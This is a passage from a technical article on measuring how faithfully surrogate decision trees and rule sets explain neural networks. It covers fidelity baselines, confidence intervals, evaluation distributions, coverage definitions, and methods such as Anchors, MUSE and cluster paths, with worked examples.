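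TreeView's forests predict the labels of new inputs and sometimes get them wrong. The formula still works if the developer groups inputs by their predicted labels, but the ceiling may be different. For numerical outputs, the best single value for a cell is the network's average output there, and the highest possible $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the network's outputs that lies between cells instead of within them.

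### When the network nearly always gives the same answer

A tree with one leaf is a partition with one cell, so its highest possible fidelity is the share of inputs that get the network's most common answer. If a network approves 95% of loan applications, a tree that approves every application has a fidelity of 95%, but a refused applicant cannot learn from it why the network refused the loan.

Suppose that the network approves 950 of 1,000 applications and refuses 50. A larger tree refuses 30 of those 50, along with 10 that the network approves. The overall scores are close, but other measures separate the two trees:

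| Measure | One leaf | Larger tree |
|---|---|---|
| Overall fidelity | 95% | 97% |
| Fidelity on the network's approvals | 100% | 98.9% |
| Fidelity on the network's refusals | 0% | 60% |
| Balanced fidelity | 50% | 79.5% |
| Improvement on the one-leaf tree | 0 | 0.40 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.65 |

Balanced fidelity is the average of the fidelities for the two classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. The improvement score is $(F - F_0)/(1 - F_0)$, where $F_0$ is the fidelity of the one-leaf tree. The larger tree removes 20 of the one-leaf tree's 50 disagreements, so its score is 0.40. Kappa here compares the classes the two models assign and subtracts the agreement that their overall rates of approval and refusal would produce by chance.

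A tree can also have high fidelity overall but low fidelity in one leaf. The network agrees with 30 of the larger tree's 40 refusals, so if all 40 come from one leaf, that leaf's fidelity is 75%. An applicant whose case ends there should rely on the 75%, because the overall 97% mostly reflects approvals. Dembinsky and colleagues list both remedies in their catalogue: fidelity for each class when the data are imbalanced, and precision for each rule, which for a tree means each leaf.

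Balanced fidelity can also mislead, because a surrogate can score highly even when the classifier disagrees with most of its "yes" answers. Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, built surrogates for an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 classes. Each surrogate answers one yes-or-no question, such as whether the classifier will call an image a beagle. If each class were equally common, a surrogate that always answered "no" would be right about 99.9% of the time, which is a good reason to balance the score. Their beagle surrogate had a balanced fidelity of about 99%. But it wrongly accepted about 1% of the images that the classifier did not call beagles, and in a natural mix such images would vastly outnumber the ones it did. Tredowicz and colleagues calculate from these error rates that if the classifier called one image in a thousand a beagle, it would agree with only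 9% of the surrogate's "yes" answers. They did not measure this figure on a natural sample.

No single score covers all these cases. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) requires a simple rule to pass four tests before it counts as a faithful substitute for a model. One test is a kappa of at least 0.8, to exclude rules that are as accurate as the model but are right on different examples. Dembinsky and colleagues found that few metrics have clear thresholds for a good explanation, and recommend comparing scores with a naive or random baseline. For a classification tree, the one-leaf tree is an obvious baseline and takes no extra work.

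### How much a test set can establish

A tree that matches the network on all 300 test inputs may still disagree with it elsewhere. If the rate of disagreement is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent draws is $(1-p)^n$. With $p$ at 1% and $n$ at 300, that chance is 4.9%. The test therefore rules out rates above about 1% at the 95% confidence level, but it would often miss a rate of 0.5%. In general, the limit is about $3/n$.

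When the test finds some disagreements, an approximate 95% interval for fidelity is

$$\hat F \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat F(1-\hat F)/n}\,,$$

where $\hat F$ is the observed share of matches. A tree that matches on 285 of 300 inputs has a measured fidelity of 95%, give or take 2.5 points. This approximation fails when there are no disagreements, because it then gives an interval of zero width.

Figures for a single class or leaf are much less certain, since they use only part of the test set. In the loan example, the fidelity of 60% on refusals comes from 50 cases and has a margin of error of about plus or minus 14 points. A leaf that receives 12 test inputs and matches the network on all of them could still disagree with it 22% of the time. The test set for the beagle surrogate contained only 64 images that the network classified as beagles, so one such image changed the balanced fidelity by 0.78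 points, as Tredowicz and colleagues report.

More data is often easy to get, because the network's own outputs serve as the labels. Three thousand inputs without a disagreement would lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%. A bank could also run its network on archived applications until it had 500 refusals, to measure fidelity on refusals more precisely.

These inputs must not have been used to fit the tree. The fitting algorithm chooses splits that improve agreement on the fitting data, so the tree's score on that data is usually too high. The perfect match in the earlier example is a case of this, since the same ten borrowers determined the splits. The same problem arises, less severely, when an analyst fits twenty trees, keeps the one with the best test score and reports that score. The analyst can avoid this by scoring the chosen tree on a third set of inputs.

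### Fidelity on which inputs?

A larger sample gives a more precise answer for one evaluation distribution, but another distribution can have a different answer. If regions $A_1, \dots, A_K$ divide the inputs, overall fidelity is a weighted average,

$$F = \sum_k \mu(A_k)\,F_k ,$$

where $\mu(A_k)$ is the share of evaluation inputs in region $k$ and $F_k$ is the fidelity there. Imagine a tree that agrees with a bank's network on 99% of salaried applicants and 70% of self-employed ones. If a tenth of applicants are self-employed, the tree's fidelity is 96.1%. If half are, it is 84.5%, although neither model has changed.

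Burger measured this effect for local surrogates. The black box was a small network trained on a version of the two half-moons dataset. Burger picked 50 points where the network gave the two classes almost equal probability, drew random inputs around each, and fitted a simple model to the network's outputs. On a separate set of random inputs, the average squared difference between the surrogate's and the network's probabilities was 0.054. For inputs within 0.3 of the point being explained, it was 0.109, about twice as large. Only 4.3% of the random inputs fell that close, so the poor agreement there hardly affected the average.

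Burger also compared each surrogate with a simple reference model $r$, using a score called Target-Model Skill:

$$\mathrm{TMS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,[(g(x)-f(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}\,[(r(x)-f(x))^2]}$$

A score of 1 means a perfect match with the network, and 0 means no improvement on the reference. $R^2$ is the special case in which the reference is the network's average output on the evaluation inputs. Burger used a similar reference, the network's average probability on the inputs used for fitting. The surrogates had an average skill of 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood and 0.258 close to the points they were meant to explain. The experiment used one synthetic dataset and points deliberately chosen at the network's decision boundary, where a simple model is likely to struggle, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. A global tree's score is also a weighted average, so the tree can score well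 overall and badly on the borderline cases that people most often ask about.

Tredowicz and colleagues found a similar drop on a larger scale. For twenty randomly chosen classes, their surrogates had an average balanced fidelity of 98.9%, but most of the "no" images in that test had little to do with the class. They then tested the surrogates on images from the five classes that the classifier treats as most similar to each class. For "frying pan", these included woks and Dutch ovens. Average balanced fidelity fell to 82.1%, and for frying pans it was 64.9%. The surrogates accepted about a third of the similar images that the classifier rejected. Fidelity on similar classes is the relevant measure for a user who asks why an image is classified as a frying pan and not a wok.

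A surrogate can also be less faithful for some groups of people than for others. *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) fitted global surrogates, including small decision trees, and compared their fidelity across subgroups. Subgroup fidelity differed from the average by 0 to 13.5 percentage points. Training the black box on equal numbers from each subgroup did not eliminate the gaps. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) uses the largest difference from the average as a summary, which an analyst could report beside the overall score.

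Artificial inputs raise another difficulty, because some may be impossible. Burger generated inputs around real records from a census dataset by adding random noise to five numerical variables. About 73% of the results broke a physical constraint, usually because a capital gain or loss was negative. Most people have neither, and noise around zero is negative half the time, so at least one of the two variables becomes negative three quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations between the variables did no better. A fidelity score on these inputs would mostly measure agreement on impossible inputs. Resampling real records from the same neighbourhood produced no violations.

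The right distribution of inputs for measuring fidelity depends on how the tree will be used. A loan officer who wants to understand typical decisions needs recent applications in their usual proportions. An auditor looking for unfair refusals may need many more borderline cases and more applications from small groups. For either purpose, a fidelity score is hard to interpret without a description of the inputs used to measure it.

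### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the data

Even with well-chosen inputs, high fidelity does not mean the surrogate predicts the real outcome well. In Eshbaugh's medical insurance example, the linear surrogate matched the network closely, but its $R^2$ against actual costs was 0.11 lower than that of a linear model fitted directly to those costs.

A short calculation shows where this difference comes from. Let $y$ be the actual cost, $h$ the best linear fit to $y$, and $g$ the best linear fit to the network $f$. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every linear function of the inputs, including $h - g$, so

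$$\mathbb{E}\,[(y-g)^2] = \mathbb{E}\,[(y-h)^2] + \mathbb{E}\,[(h-g)^2] .$$

The difference $h-g$ is the best linear fit to $y-f$, the network's errors. The surrogate therefore does worse than the direct model by exactly the part of those errors that a linear function of the inputs could predict.

The linear part of the network's error would equal 0.11 of the variance in costs, and the network's entire error equals 0.13. About 85% of the network's squared error would then follow a linear pattern. That is a lot, because a simple linear correction could have removed it. The calculation is exact only if the linear models are scored on the data they were fitted to, so differences between training and test data may explain some of the gap. If the network's errors had contained no linear pattern, the surrogate would have predicted costs as well as the direct model.

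The loss of accuracy doesn't mean that the surrogate failed as an explanation, since a faithful surrogate should reproduce the network's errors.

For a tree with fixed leaves and numerical outputs, the same argument applies to each leaf. A surrogate tree stores the network's average output in each leaf, whereas an ordinary tree stores the average outcome. The surrogate is less accurate only in leaves where these averages differ. In practice, the two trees would also choose different splits, which could widen or narrow the gap in accuracy.

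For classes, the earlier inequality limits the loss, since a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most $1-F$. Suppose a network is right on 90% of cases, an ordinary tree on 87%, and a surrogate tree has a fidelity of 95%. The surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. It might be worse than the ordinary tree, because the possible loss of five points is larger than the network's lead of three.

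Eshbaugh's other experiment, on house prices in California, also shows that fidelity and accuracy need not change together. Eshbaugh trained the network only on the middle 80% of the data by income, then tested it and a linear surrogate on that group and on the lowest and highest tenths. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network was about 0.65 in both the middle and highest-income groups, but the surrogate predicted actual prices less accurately than the network in the middle group and more accurately in the highest-income group. In the lowest-income group, its $R^2$ against the network fell to 0.289. Eshbaugh attributes this to the network behaving in a strongly nonlinear way in that group. The drop may also be partly due to the denominator of $R^2$, which would be smaller if the network's predictions vary less among low-income homes.

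An analyst who wants to know whether the network is worth explaining should therefore also fit an ordinary tree to the true labels, as Dembinsky and colleagues recommend for surrogates. If that tree is as accurate as the network, the bank could use it to make the decisions instead, and fidelity to the network would no longer matter.

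## What does coverage measure?

An analyst can raise a surrogate's fidelity by leaving out the inputs it handles badly. Coverage measures how much remains, but researchers use the word for at least four quantities. Dembinsky and colleagues found only two frameworks that treat coverage as a separate criterion, and added another definition to clarify the term.

### Four definitions

The ten borrowers from the first example, labelled with the network's predictions, show how the definitions differ:

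| What coverage measures | Example | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the region on which the analyst fits the surrogate | A tree for incomes above 31 only | All incomes above 31 (six borrowers) |
| Share of inputs that satisfy one rule | "Income ≤ 31: default" | 40% |
| Share of inputs that satisfy at least one rule in a set | "Income ≤ 31: default" and "debt > 10: default" | 50% |
| Share of inputs on which the surrogate fits acceptably | A one-leaf tree that always predicts default | 50% |

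Poyiadzi and colleagues measure coverage by the size of the region, which they set by choosing the radius of a sphere around the input being explained. A radius is easy to control but hard to compare across datasets. Halving it leaves a quarter of the area with two variables, but about a thousandth of the volume with ten. The sphere may also contain many real inputs or almost none. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge that the sphere is a very generic choice, and suggest stretching it by different amounts along different variables.

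Counting inputs avoids this problem. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) defines the coverage of a rule as the probability that a random input satisfies it. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026), which extracts rules from a type of graph network, reports this figure alongside fidelity and the number of rules. For a set of rules, the usual figure is the share of inputs that satisfy at least one of them. Adding up the rules' individual coverages would count some inputs more than once if the rules overlap.

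Of the four definitions, only the one based on acceptable fit depends on fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends this definition for local surrogates. The tree that always predicts default applies to all ten borrowers, so its coverage is 100% if the analyst counts the inputs that reach a rule, but 50% if the analyst counts the inputs on which the tree matches the network.

### Withholding weak leaves

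In a complete tree, every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the reader never has to choose between two rules. *ReasonX* lists this as an advantage over other rule-based explanations. But any complete tree has 100% coverage, even one with random answers in its leaves, so full coverage is no evidence that the tree is good.

Coverage becomes informative when the analyst withholds the leaves that match the network poorly. If $S$ is the set of leaves that remain, $\pi_j$ the share of inputs in leaf $j$ and $F_j$ the fidelity there, then

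$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{j \in S} \pi_j, \qquad \text{fidelity on covered inputs} = \frac{\sum_{j \in S} \pi_j F_j}{\sum_{j \in S} \pi_j}.$$

Take an invented tree with five leaves, listed from the most faithful to the least. The last two columns give the results of keeping that leaf and all the leaves above it:

| Leaf | Share of inputs | Fidelity in leaf | Coverage | Fidelity on covered inputs |
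|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 99% | 40% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 97% | 65% | 98.2% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 85% | 96.3% |
| 4 | 10% | 75% | 95% | 94.1% |
| 5 | 5% | 60% | 100% | 92.4% |

The complete tree has a fidelity of 92.4%. Withholding the last two leaves raises this to 96.3% and lowers the coverage to 85%. Those two leaves receive 15% of the inputs but account for 59% of the disagreements with the network.

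Withholding leaves doesn't improve the tree. An applicant who reaches one of the withheld leaves now gets no explanation, instead of one that contradicts the network three times in ten. That may suit a loan officer who wants reliable explanations for most cases, but it is less useful to an auditor, who may care most about the cases the tree can't explain.

*ReasonX* includes an experiment of this kind on census data, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The black box was a large ensemble of trees, and the surrogate was a tree of depth three with a fidelity of 92.1%. The tool returns a rule only if the input's leaf reaches a minimum confidence that the user sets. Raising that minimum from 0.80 to 0.95 reduced the share of test inputs that got a rule from 81% to 70%. The rules' average precision, which is how often inputs that satisfy a rule get the answer it predicts,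 rose from 96.4% to 97.9%.

Over the same range, the average coverage of the individual rules rose from 60.7% to 69.4%, because the stricter setting had removed answers that came from narrower leaves. A paper that reported only this average would give the impression that the explanations had become more general, even though fewer people received one.

### The trade-off with complexity

Fidelity and coverage can both reach 100% if the tree can be any size. *LIMEtree* (2020) gives the case in which every variable is a yes-or-no question. With $d$ variables there are $2^d$ possible inputs, so a tree with $2^d$ leaves can give each input its own leaf and copy the black box exactly. Ten variables may require 1,024 leaves, and twenty may require more than a million. Unless the black box is simple, a tree that people can read has to give up some fidelity or coverage.

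Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest that the user decide which of the three quantities to fix. One user might fix the region and the maximum size of the surrogate, then look for the highest fidelity. Another might require a minimum fidelity and see how large a surrogate different regions need. When they fitted trees of unlimited depth to smaller and smaller regions of a toy dataset of circles, the trees became simpler while fidelity stayed high. They saw a similar pattern with linear models on a diabetes dataset, where smaller regions generally allowed higher fidelity with fewer variables.

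A region can also be too small to be useful. In *ReasonX*, local surrogate trees for a German credit dataset had an average fidelity of 95.2%, but they could be used to find what would have changed the decision in only 65% of cases. This is probably because the black box classified every input in some neighbourhoods the same way. A one-leaf tree matches the black box perfectly in such a neighbourhood without explaining its decisions.

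A larger tree can improve both fidelity and coverage. In the census experiment, a surrogate of depth five returned a rule for 76% of inputs at the strictest setting, compared with 70% for the tree of depth three. Its rules were also slightly more precise, at 98.8%. But they were longer, averaging four conditions instead of three, and the tree could have 32 leaves instead of eight.

### Rule sets with gaps and overlaps

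Unlike the leaves of a tree, separate if-then rules can leave some inputs without an answer and give others several answers. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) introduced BETA, a method that penalises both problems. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) developed it further as MUSE.

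Both methods produce rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group, such as men under 50, and the inner rules describe the black box's predictions for that group. In one example, an inner rule predicts depression for men under 50 who have a history of depression and report insomnia, melancholy and tiredness. Users can choose the variables for the outer conditions, for instance to compare smokers with non-smokers.

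Apart from some constants, the methods look for the set of rules $R$ that maximises

$$\lambda_4\,\text{cover}(R) - \lambda_5\,\text{disagreement}(R) - \lambda_3\,\text{ruleoverlap}(R) - \lambda_1\,\text{numpreds}(R) - \lambda_2\,\text{featureoverlap}(R).$$

The weights $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_5$ set the importance of each term:

- *cover* is the number of inputs that satisfy at least one rule.
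- *disagreement* counts, for each rule, the inputs that satisfy it but get a different class from the black box.
- *ruleoverlap* counts the inputs that satisfy two rules at once, summed over all pairs of rules.
- *numpreds* is the total number of conditions.
- *featureoverlap* counts the variables that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule.

Fixed limits also keep the explanation small. The MUSE experiments allowed at most 20 rules and five different outer conditions.

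Suppose the rule set for the ten borrowers consists of "income ≤ 31: default" and "debt ≤ 10: repay". Nine borrowers satisfy at least one rule, and borrower 8 satisfies neither. Borrowers 1 to 4 satisfy both rules and get contradictory answers.

BETA and MUSE resolve such conflicts in favour of the rule that agrees with the black box more often, which here is the income rule. An input that no rule covers gets the black box's most common answer among the uncovered training inputs, which for borrower 8 is "default". The final answers match the network for all ten borrowers, so the fidelity is 100%, even though one borrower has no explanation and four have two conflicting ones. The objective penalises these faults, but they do not lower the fidelity score.

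The optimisation algorithm is guaranteed to return a result that scores at least about a fifth of the best possible total. This guarantee is weak because the total includes large constants that keep it from being negative. With equal weights, an empty set of rules already scores at least half the maximum, so the guarantee does not ensure any coverage.

Lakkaraju and colleagues found that 95% to 98% of inputs satisfied at least one rule, and that overlap was only 1% to 2%. Much of this is due to the tuning procedure described in the MUSE paper, which stopped adjusting a weight when coverage on a validation sample fell below 95% or when more than 5% of the sample satisfied several rules. Because high coverage was mostly a requirement, the fidelity the rules achieved under it is more informative. For a five-layer network that predicts depression, BETA matched about 85% of the network's answers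 with five outer conditions.

To test whether people could follow the rules, Lakkaraju and colleagues recruited 33 participants online. Each saw rules from one of three methods, chosen at random: MUSE; IDS, an older method that produces unordered rules; or BDL, which produces an ordered list. They then answered five questions, such as whether a 65-year-old woman was certain to be labelled healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using MUSE rules whose outer conditions matched the variables in the question.

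| Rules shown | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 seconds |
| MUSE, customised to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |

The BETA paper reports identical numbers, so the two papers probably describe the same study. The differences in time are large, but the differences in accuracy come from only a few answers. If the three groups were equal in size, each answered 55 questions, and the MUSE group gave about three more correct answers than the IDS group. The customised condition also assumed that users would pick exactly the right variables.

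The researchers marked the answers against the rules, not against the network, so the study measured whether people can read the explanation. A set of rules with low fidelity could have scored just as well. In a further survey, all 12 participants preferred MUSE to LIME, a local surrogate method, for answering such questions, since LIME does not specify where each local model applies.

### Fixing precision and maximising coverage

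BETA and MUSE combine fidelity and coverage in one score, so a gain in one can compensate for a loss in the other. Anchors instead sets a minimum for precision and then looks for the rule with the most coverage. For an input $x$, an anchor is a rule $A$ that $x$ satisfies and that nearly guarantees the black box's answer. If $z$ is a random input from a chosen distribution, then

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr[f(z) = f(x) \mid z \text{ satisfies } A], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr[z \text{ satisfies } A].$$

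The method maximises $\text{cov}(A)$ among rules whose precision is at least $\tau$ with high probability. Ribeiro and colleagues set $\tau$ to 95%.

The search starts with an empty rule, which covers everything but usually has low precision. It then adds one condition at a time, estimating each candidate's precision by querying the black box on inputs that satisfy the candidate. Anchors keeps ten candidates at each step, rather than one as in a greedy search, so an early mistake does less harm. It returns the rule with the highest coverage among those that reach the required precision. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, and *MAnchors* (2025), which proposes a faster version, describes the search as moving gradually from a general explanation to a specific one.

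The search must add more conditions for some inputs than for others. In the census data, one anchor for a predicted income above $50,000 has three conditions: the person lives in the United States, is married and works more than 45 hours a week. The model gave another person a 57% probability of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction needed conditions on nine of the twelve attributes. Hardly anyone else would satisfy all nine. The user learns little from such a rule except that the case is close to the decision boundary.

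Ribeiro and colleagues measured the precision and coverage of anchors on three tabular datasets, with three types of model for each. The anchors had an average precision of 93% to 99.7% on test data, but a single anchor covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of the inputs. A well-chosen set of anchors can cover much more. In the data on released prisoners, a random anchor for one model covered 4.8% of cases on average, while ten anchors selected to cover as many cases as possible covered about half.

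They also tested whether explanations help people predict the model's answers. Twenty-six students with some training in machine learning saw one or two explanations and then guessed the model's answers for new cases. The students could answer "I don't know", so coverage here means the share of cases for which they made a prediction, and precision means the share of those predictions that were right.

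| Task | Explanations seen | LIME: precision | LIME: coverage | Anchors: precision | Anchors: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1 | 68.3% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Income | 2 | 89.9% | 78.5% | 87.4% | 62.3% |
| Rearrest | 1 | 98.1% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Rearrest | 2 | 72.9% | 63.1% | 95.8% | 45.4% |
| Questions about image 1 | 1 | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 31.9% |
| Questions about image 2 | 1 | 76.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

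The clearest benefit of anchors is that people knew when not to guess. Anchors also led to high precision more consistently, and participants answered faster with them. But their coverage was lower in every row, and LIME did better overall in two of the six rows. After one explanation on the rearrest task, for example, LIME users were just as precise and made predictions for more than twice as many cases.

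### Letting the rules make the decision

An anchor holds only with high probability, so two applicants who satisfy the same rule can still get different decisions. *Partially Interpretable Models with Guarantees on Coverage and Accuracy* (Frost, Lipton and colleagues, 2024) changes the system to remove this possibility. A short list of rules decides the cases it covers, and the black box decides the rest. The rule is then the true reason for the decision in every covered case. Coverage is the share of cases that the rules decide, which *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) calls "transparency".

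The algorithm considers only rules that cover a minimum number of new training examples. At each step, it adds the one with the lowest ratio of mistakes to newly covered examples, and it stops when the list reaches a target coverage. Suppose the best possible list has $k$ rules, covers a share $c$ of the examples and is wrong on a share $b$ of those. For any $0 < \alpha < \beta < 1$, suitable settings guarantee a list with

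$$\text{at most } \frac{k}{\alpha} \text{ rules}, \qquad \text{coverage at least } (1-\beta)c, \qquad \text{mistakes at most } \frac{b}{\beta-\alpha}.$$

The bound on mistakes follows from an averaging argument. Until the algorithm reaches its target, at least a share $\beta$ of the examples covered by the best list remain. Rules too small to qualify cover at most a share $\alpha$ of the best list's examples, so the qualifying rules cover at least $\beta - \alpha$. Even if these rules make all the best list's mistakes, their average mistake rate is at most $b/(\beta-\alpha)$, so at least one of them has a rate no higher than that.

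With $\alpha = 1/4$ and $\beta = 1/2$, the result has at most $4k$ rules, at least half the best coverage and at most four times the mistake rate. If the best list had five rules, covered 80% of cases and was wrong on 2% of them, the algorithm might return 20 rules that cover 40% and are wrong on 8%. Its rules may also be longer, because each can combine up to $k$ of the original conditions. The guarantee is loose, but unlike the one for BETA and MUSE, it limits the number of rules, the loss of coverage and the mistake rate separately.

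The results on real data were much better than this worst case. Frost and colleagues tested 13 datasets and, for each, chose the longest list that raised the validation error by no more than half a percentage point. The rules decided 68.6% of test cases on average, with a median of 80.1%, and accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points. Coverage varied widely, from 12.4% on a heart disease dataset to 99.9% on one about reoffending. On the reoffending dataset, 15 rules were almost as accurate as the neural network, so there was little reason to use the network.

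These mistakes are errors against the true labels, because the rules are part of the decision system and do not imitate the black box. But the proof works for any labels, so an analyst who trained the list on the network's predictions would get a partial surrogate, with the same limits on its size, coverage and disagreement with the network on the training data.

### Covering the data with a few local models

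Another way to increase coverage is to combine local surrogates. Seppäläinen and colleagues start with several hundred, typically 500, and select a handful that together fit most of the data. In their method, ExplainReduce, a set $S$ of local models covers an input if at least one of them comes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the black box's output:

$$C(S,\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Big|\Big\{\,j : \min_{i \in S}\, \ell\big(g_i(x_j), f(x_j)\big) \le \varepsilon \Big\}\Big| .$$

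Here $\ell$ measures the difference between the outputs of local model $g_i$ and the black box $f$ on input $x_j$, and $n$ is the number of inputs. One version of the method repeatedly adds the model that covers the most new inputs until it has $k$ models. By a classic result, its coverage is at least 63% of the best that any $k$ models could achieve, or at least 67% for five models. Seppäläinen and colleagues found that its coverage was usually close to the best possible.

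In tests on twelve datasets, five models were often about as faithful on new data as the full set of local explanations. On the census data, a single linear model for the whole dataset covered only about 60% of the inputs.

This definition of coverage can be too generous, because it uses the black box's output to pick the best model for each input. For example, a bank's network that predicts whether applicants will repay or default could be given two models, one that always predicts "repay" and one that always predicts "default". If $\ell$ only checks whether the classes match, the pair has 100% coverage, because the network's prediction for each applicant matches one of the two models. But the pair explains nothing, because the reader can't tell which model to use without first running the network.

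ExplainReduce handles a new input by finding the nearest training input and using the model assigned to it. The fidelity scores on new data include any errors from this step, so they are better evidence than the coverage figures. Seppäläinen and colleagues acknowledge that the step has obvious limitations, since the result depends on how the analyst measures distance. A surrogate tree instead uses its own tests to assign each new input to a leaf.

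## How else can a tree or rules be read from hidden activations?

TreeView clusters a layer's neurons, then the inputs, and fits a tree to the resulting labels. Other methods divide hidden activations differently, which affects what a reader has to interpret and how to check it.

| Method | What it divides | What a test or label refers to | How its developers score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster paths | Activations of several layers, by k-means | The nearest cluster centre in each layer | Agreement between the network and a random forest fitted to the paths |
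| YASENN | Activations of every layer, by one small tree per layer | The leaf that an input reaches in each tree | Difference between the trees' combined output and the network's |
| Feature-guided analysis | Activations of one layer, by a tree | Thresholds on single neurons | Precision and recall for a named feature |
| Object-part trees | Images, by what contributed to their scores | Similarity to a typical pattern of contributions | Accuracy, and the match between estimated and actual contributions |
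| Sparse oblique trees | Activations of one layer, by slanted cuts | Weighted sums of activations | Test error, and a comparison of predictions |

### Paths through clustered layers

Kroeger and Bindschaedler introduced cluster paths in October 2025. They leave the neurons ungrouped and run k-means separately on the activations of each chosen layer. For a new input, the analyst finds the nearest cluster centre in every layer and writes down the labels in order, for example 2 → 5 → 1. If $a_\ell(x)$ is the list of activations in layer $\ell$ and $\mu_{\ell k}$ is the centre of that layer's cluster $k$, the path is

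$$\gamma(x) = (c_1(x), \dots, c_L(x)), \qquad c_\ell(x) = \arg\min_k \lVert a_\ell(x) - \mu_{\ell k} \rVert .$$

The labels come straight from the activations, so the errors made by TreeView's forest can't occur. But a path has no link to named input variables, so people have to work out its meaning by looking at the images that share it.

Kroeger and Bindschaedler measure complexity by the number of possible paths, which is the product of the cluster counts, $\Omega = \prod_\ell K_\ell$.

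This measure can greatly overstate how many paths a reader would have to inspect, because most of the possible paths may be empty, like most of TreeView's cells. Kroeger and Bindschaedler clustered four layers of a vision transformer, a large image classifier that processes a picture as a sequence of small patches. With 20, 20, 20 and 100 clusters, there were 800,000 possible paths, but only 28,712 occurred. That is still far too many to inspect, and the 1,000 most common paths covered only 47% of the images in the dataset.

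To speed up the reading, they showed a language model grids of images from paths that differ in one layer and asked it to name the difference. It suggested labels such as "Cool blue hues" and "Geometric patterns". These labels describe what the images in a cluster have in common, which may not be what the network responds to.

### A planted colour cue

Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network with a known flaw to use as a test. They pasted a coloured patch on each cat and dog image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The patch colour matched the animal in 90% of the training images, with red for cats and blue for dogs. The network reached 96.5% accuracy on test images with the same pattern, but only 54% when the colours were random, which is barely better than guessing.

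They then clustered four layers, using two clusters in each of the first three and three in the last. Of the 24 possible paths, three contained 9,997 of the 10,000 images:

| Path | Images | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | Blue on 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | Red on 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | Mixed |

The paths sort the images by patch colour, but the last label alone distinguishes these three paths, and the last layer holds the network's class scores. The three earlier labels only separate the blue patches from everything else. A table of the network's answers against patch colours would have revealed much the same flaw. The researchers also knew what to look for, whereas someone auditing an unfamiliar network would have to spot the cue in the images, which could be much harder if the cue were subtler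 than a bright square.

Another of their measures, weighted purity, is the share of images that belong to the most common true class on their path. The same formula gives a partition's ceiling on fidelity when the network's answers replace the true labels. Weighted purity was 0.96 on the normal test images and 0.54 on those with random colours. The network itself was right on only 54% of the images with random colours, so the drop doesn't mean that the paths followed the network less closely.

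### What a forest's score says about a path

To measure faithfulness, Kroeger and Bindschaedler fit a random forest of 100 trees on 80% of the inputs to predict the network's answer from the path, then score it on the rest. Their main test used a network that sorts celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset by hair type (bald, black, blond, brown or grey). They clustered three hidden layers and the layer of class scores, with five clusters in each hidden layer.

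| Labels given to the forest | Possible paths | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Class scores only, 5 clusters | 5 | 71% |
| Three hidden layers only | 125 | 78% |
| All four layers, 5 clusters for the class scores | 625 | 81% |
| All four layers, 10 clusters for the class scores | 1,250 | 88% |
| All four layers, 15 clusters for the class scores | 1,875 | about 90% |

The headline figure of 90% depends heavily on the last layer, where a fine enough division of the class scores would completely determine the network's answer. Going from 5 to 15 clusters there adds nine points but no information about the hidden layers. The 78% is more relevant to those layers, but it needs a baseline for comparison because the hair colours were probably not equally common. The researchers weighted the classes during training, a usual remedy for imbalance.

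A forest that receives only path labels amounts to a lookup table with one row per path, however many trees it has. Its score estimates how well such a table would predict the network's answers. The score doesn't show that a single shallow tree could predict them equally well. Fitting one to the same labels and reporting its fidelity would test this.

The score also doesn't test the meaning that people give to a path. Two of the paths to "blond" differed only in the first clustered layer. One contained mostly darker blond women against warm backgrounds, along with several brown-haired people whom the network had misclassified. The other contained platinum-blond portraits against black or white backgrounds, with no errors among the images shown. Kroeger and Bindschaedler suggest that background colour and gender caused the mistakes. This is plausible, but the forest would score 90% even if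 it were false. Replacing the backgrounds and running the network again would be a better test.

### Do the paths stay the same?

Kroeger and Bindschaedler also report that paths keep 96% agreement when they add random noise to the portraits, where agreement is the average share of layers in which an image keeps its cluster. In their detailed results, however, agreement falls as the noise increases, from at least 97% at standard deviations up to 0.10 to 90% at 0.25 and below 40% at 0.50 and above.

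Averaging over layers makes the paths look more stable than they are. With four layers, 90% agreement means that between 10% and 40% of images changed path, depending on whether the changes were concentrated in a few images or spread over many.

Shifting portraits by up to 5% of their width and height had a larger effect, lowering path agreement to about 81%, while the network kept its answer on about 91% of them. Kroeger and Bindschaedler see this as an early warning that the network's internal representation is drifting. Another explanation is that many images lie close to a border between clusters, where a tiny change in activations can change the cluster label. Kroeger and Bindschaedler acknowledge that k-means discards distances and that similar problems arise near borders, so a changed path is weak evidence of a real change in the network's processing.

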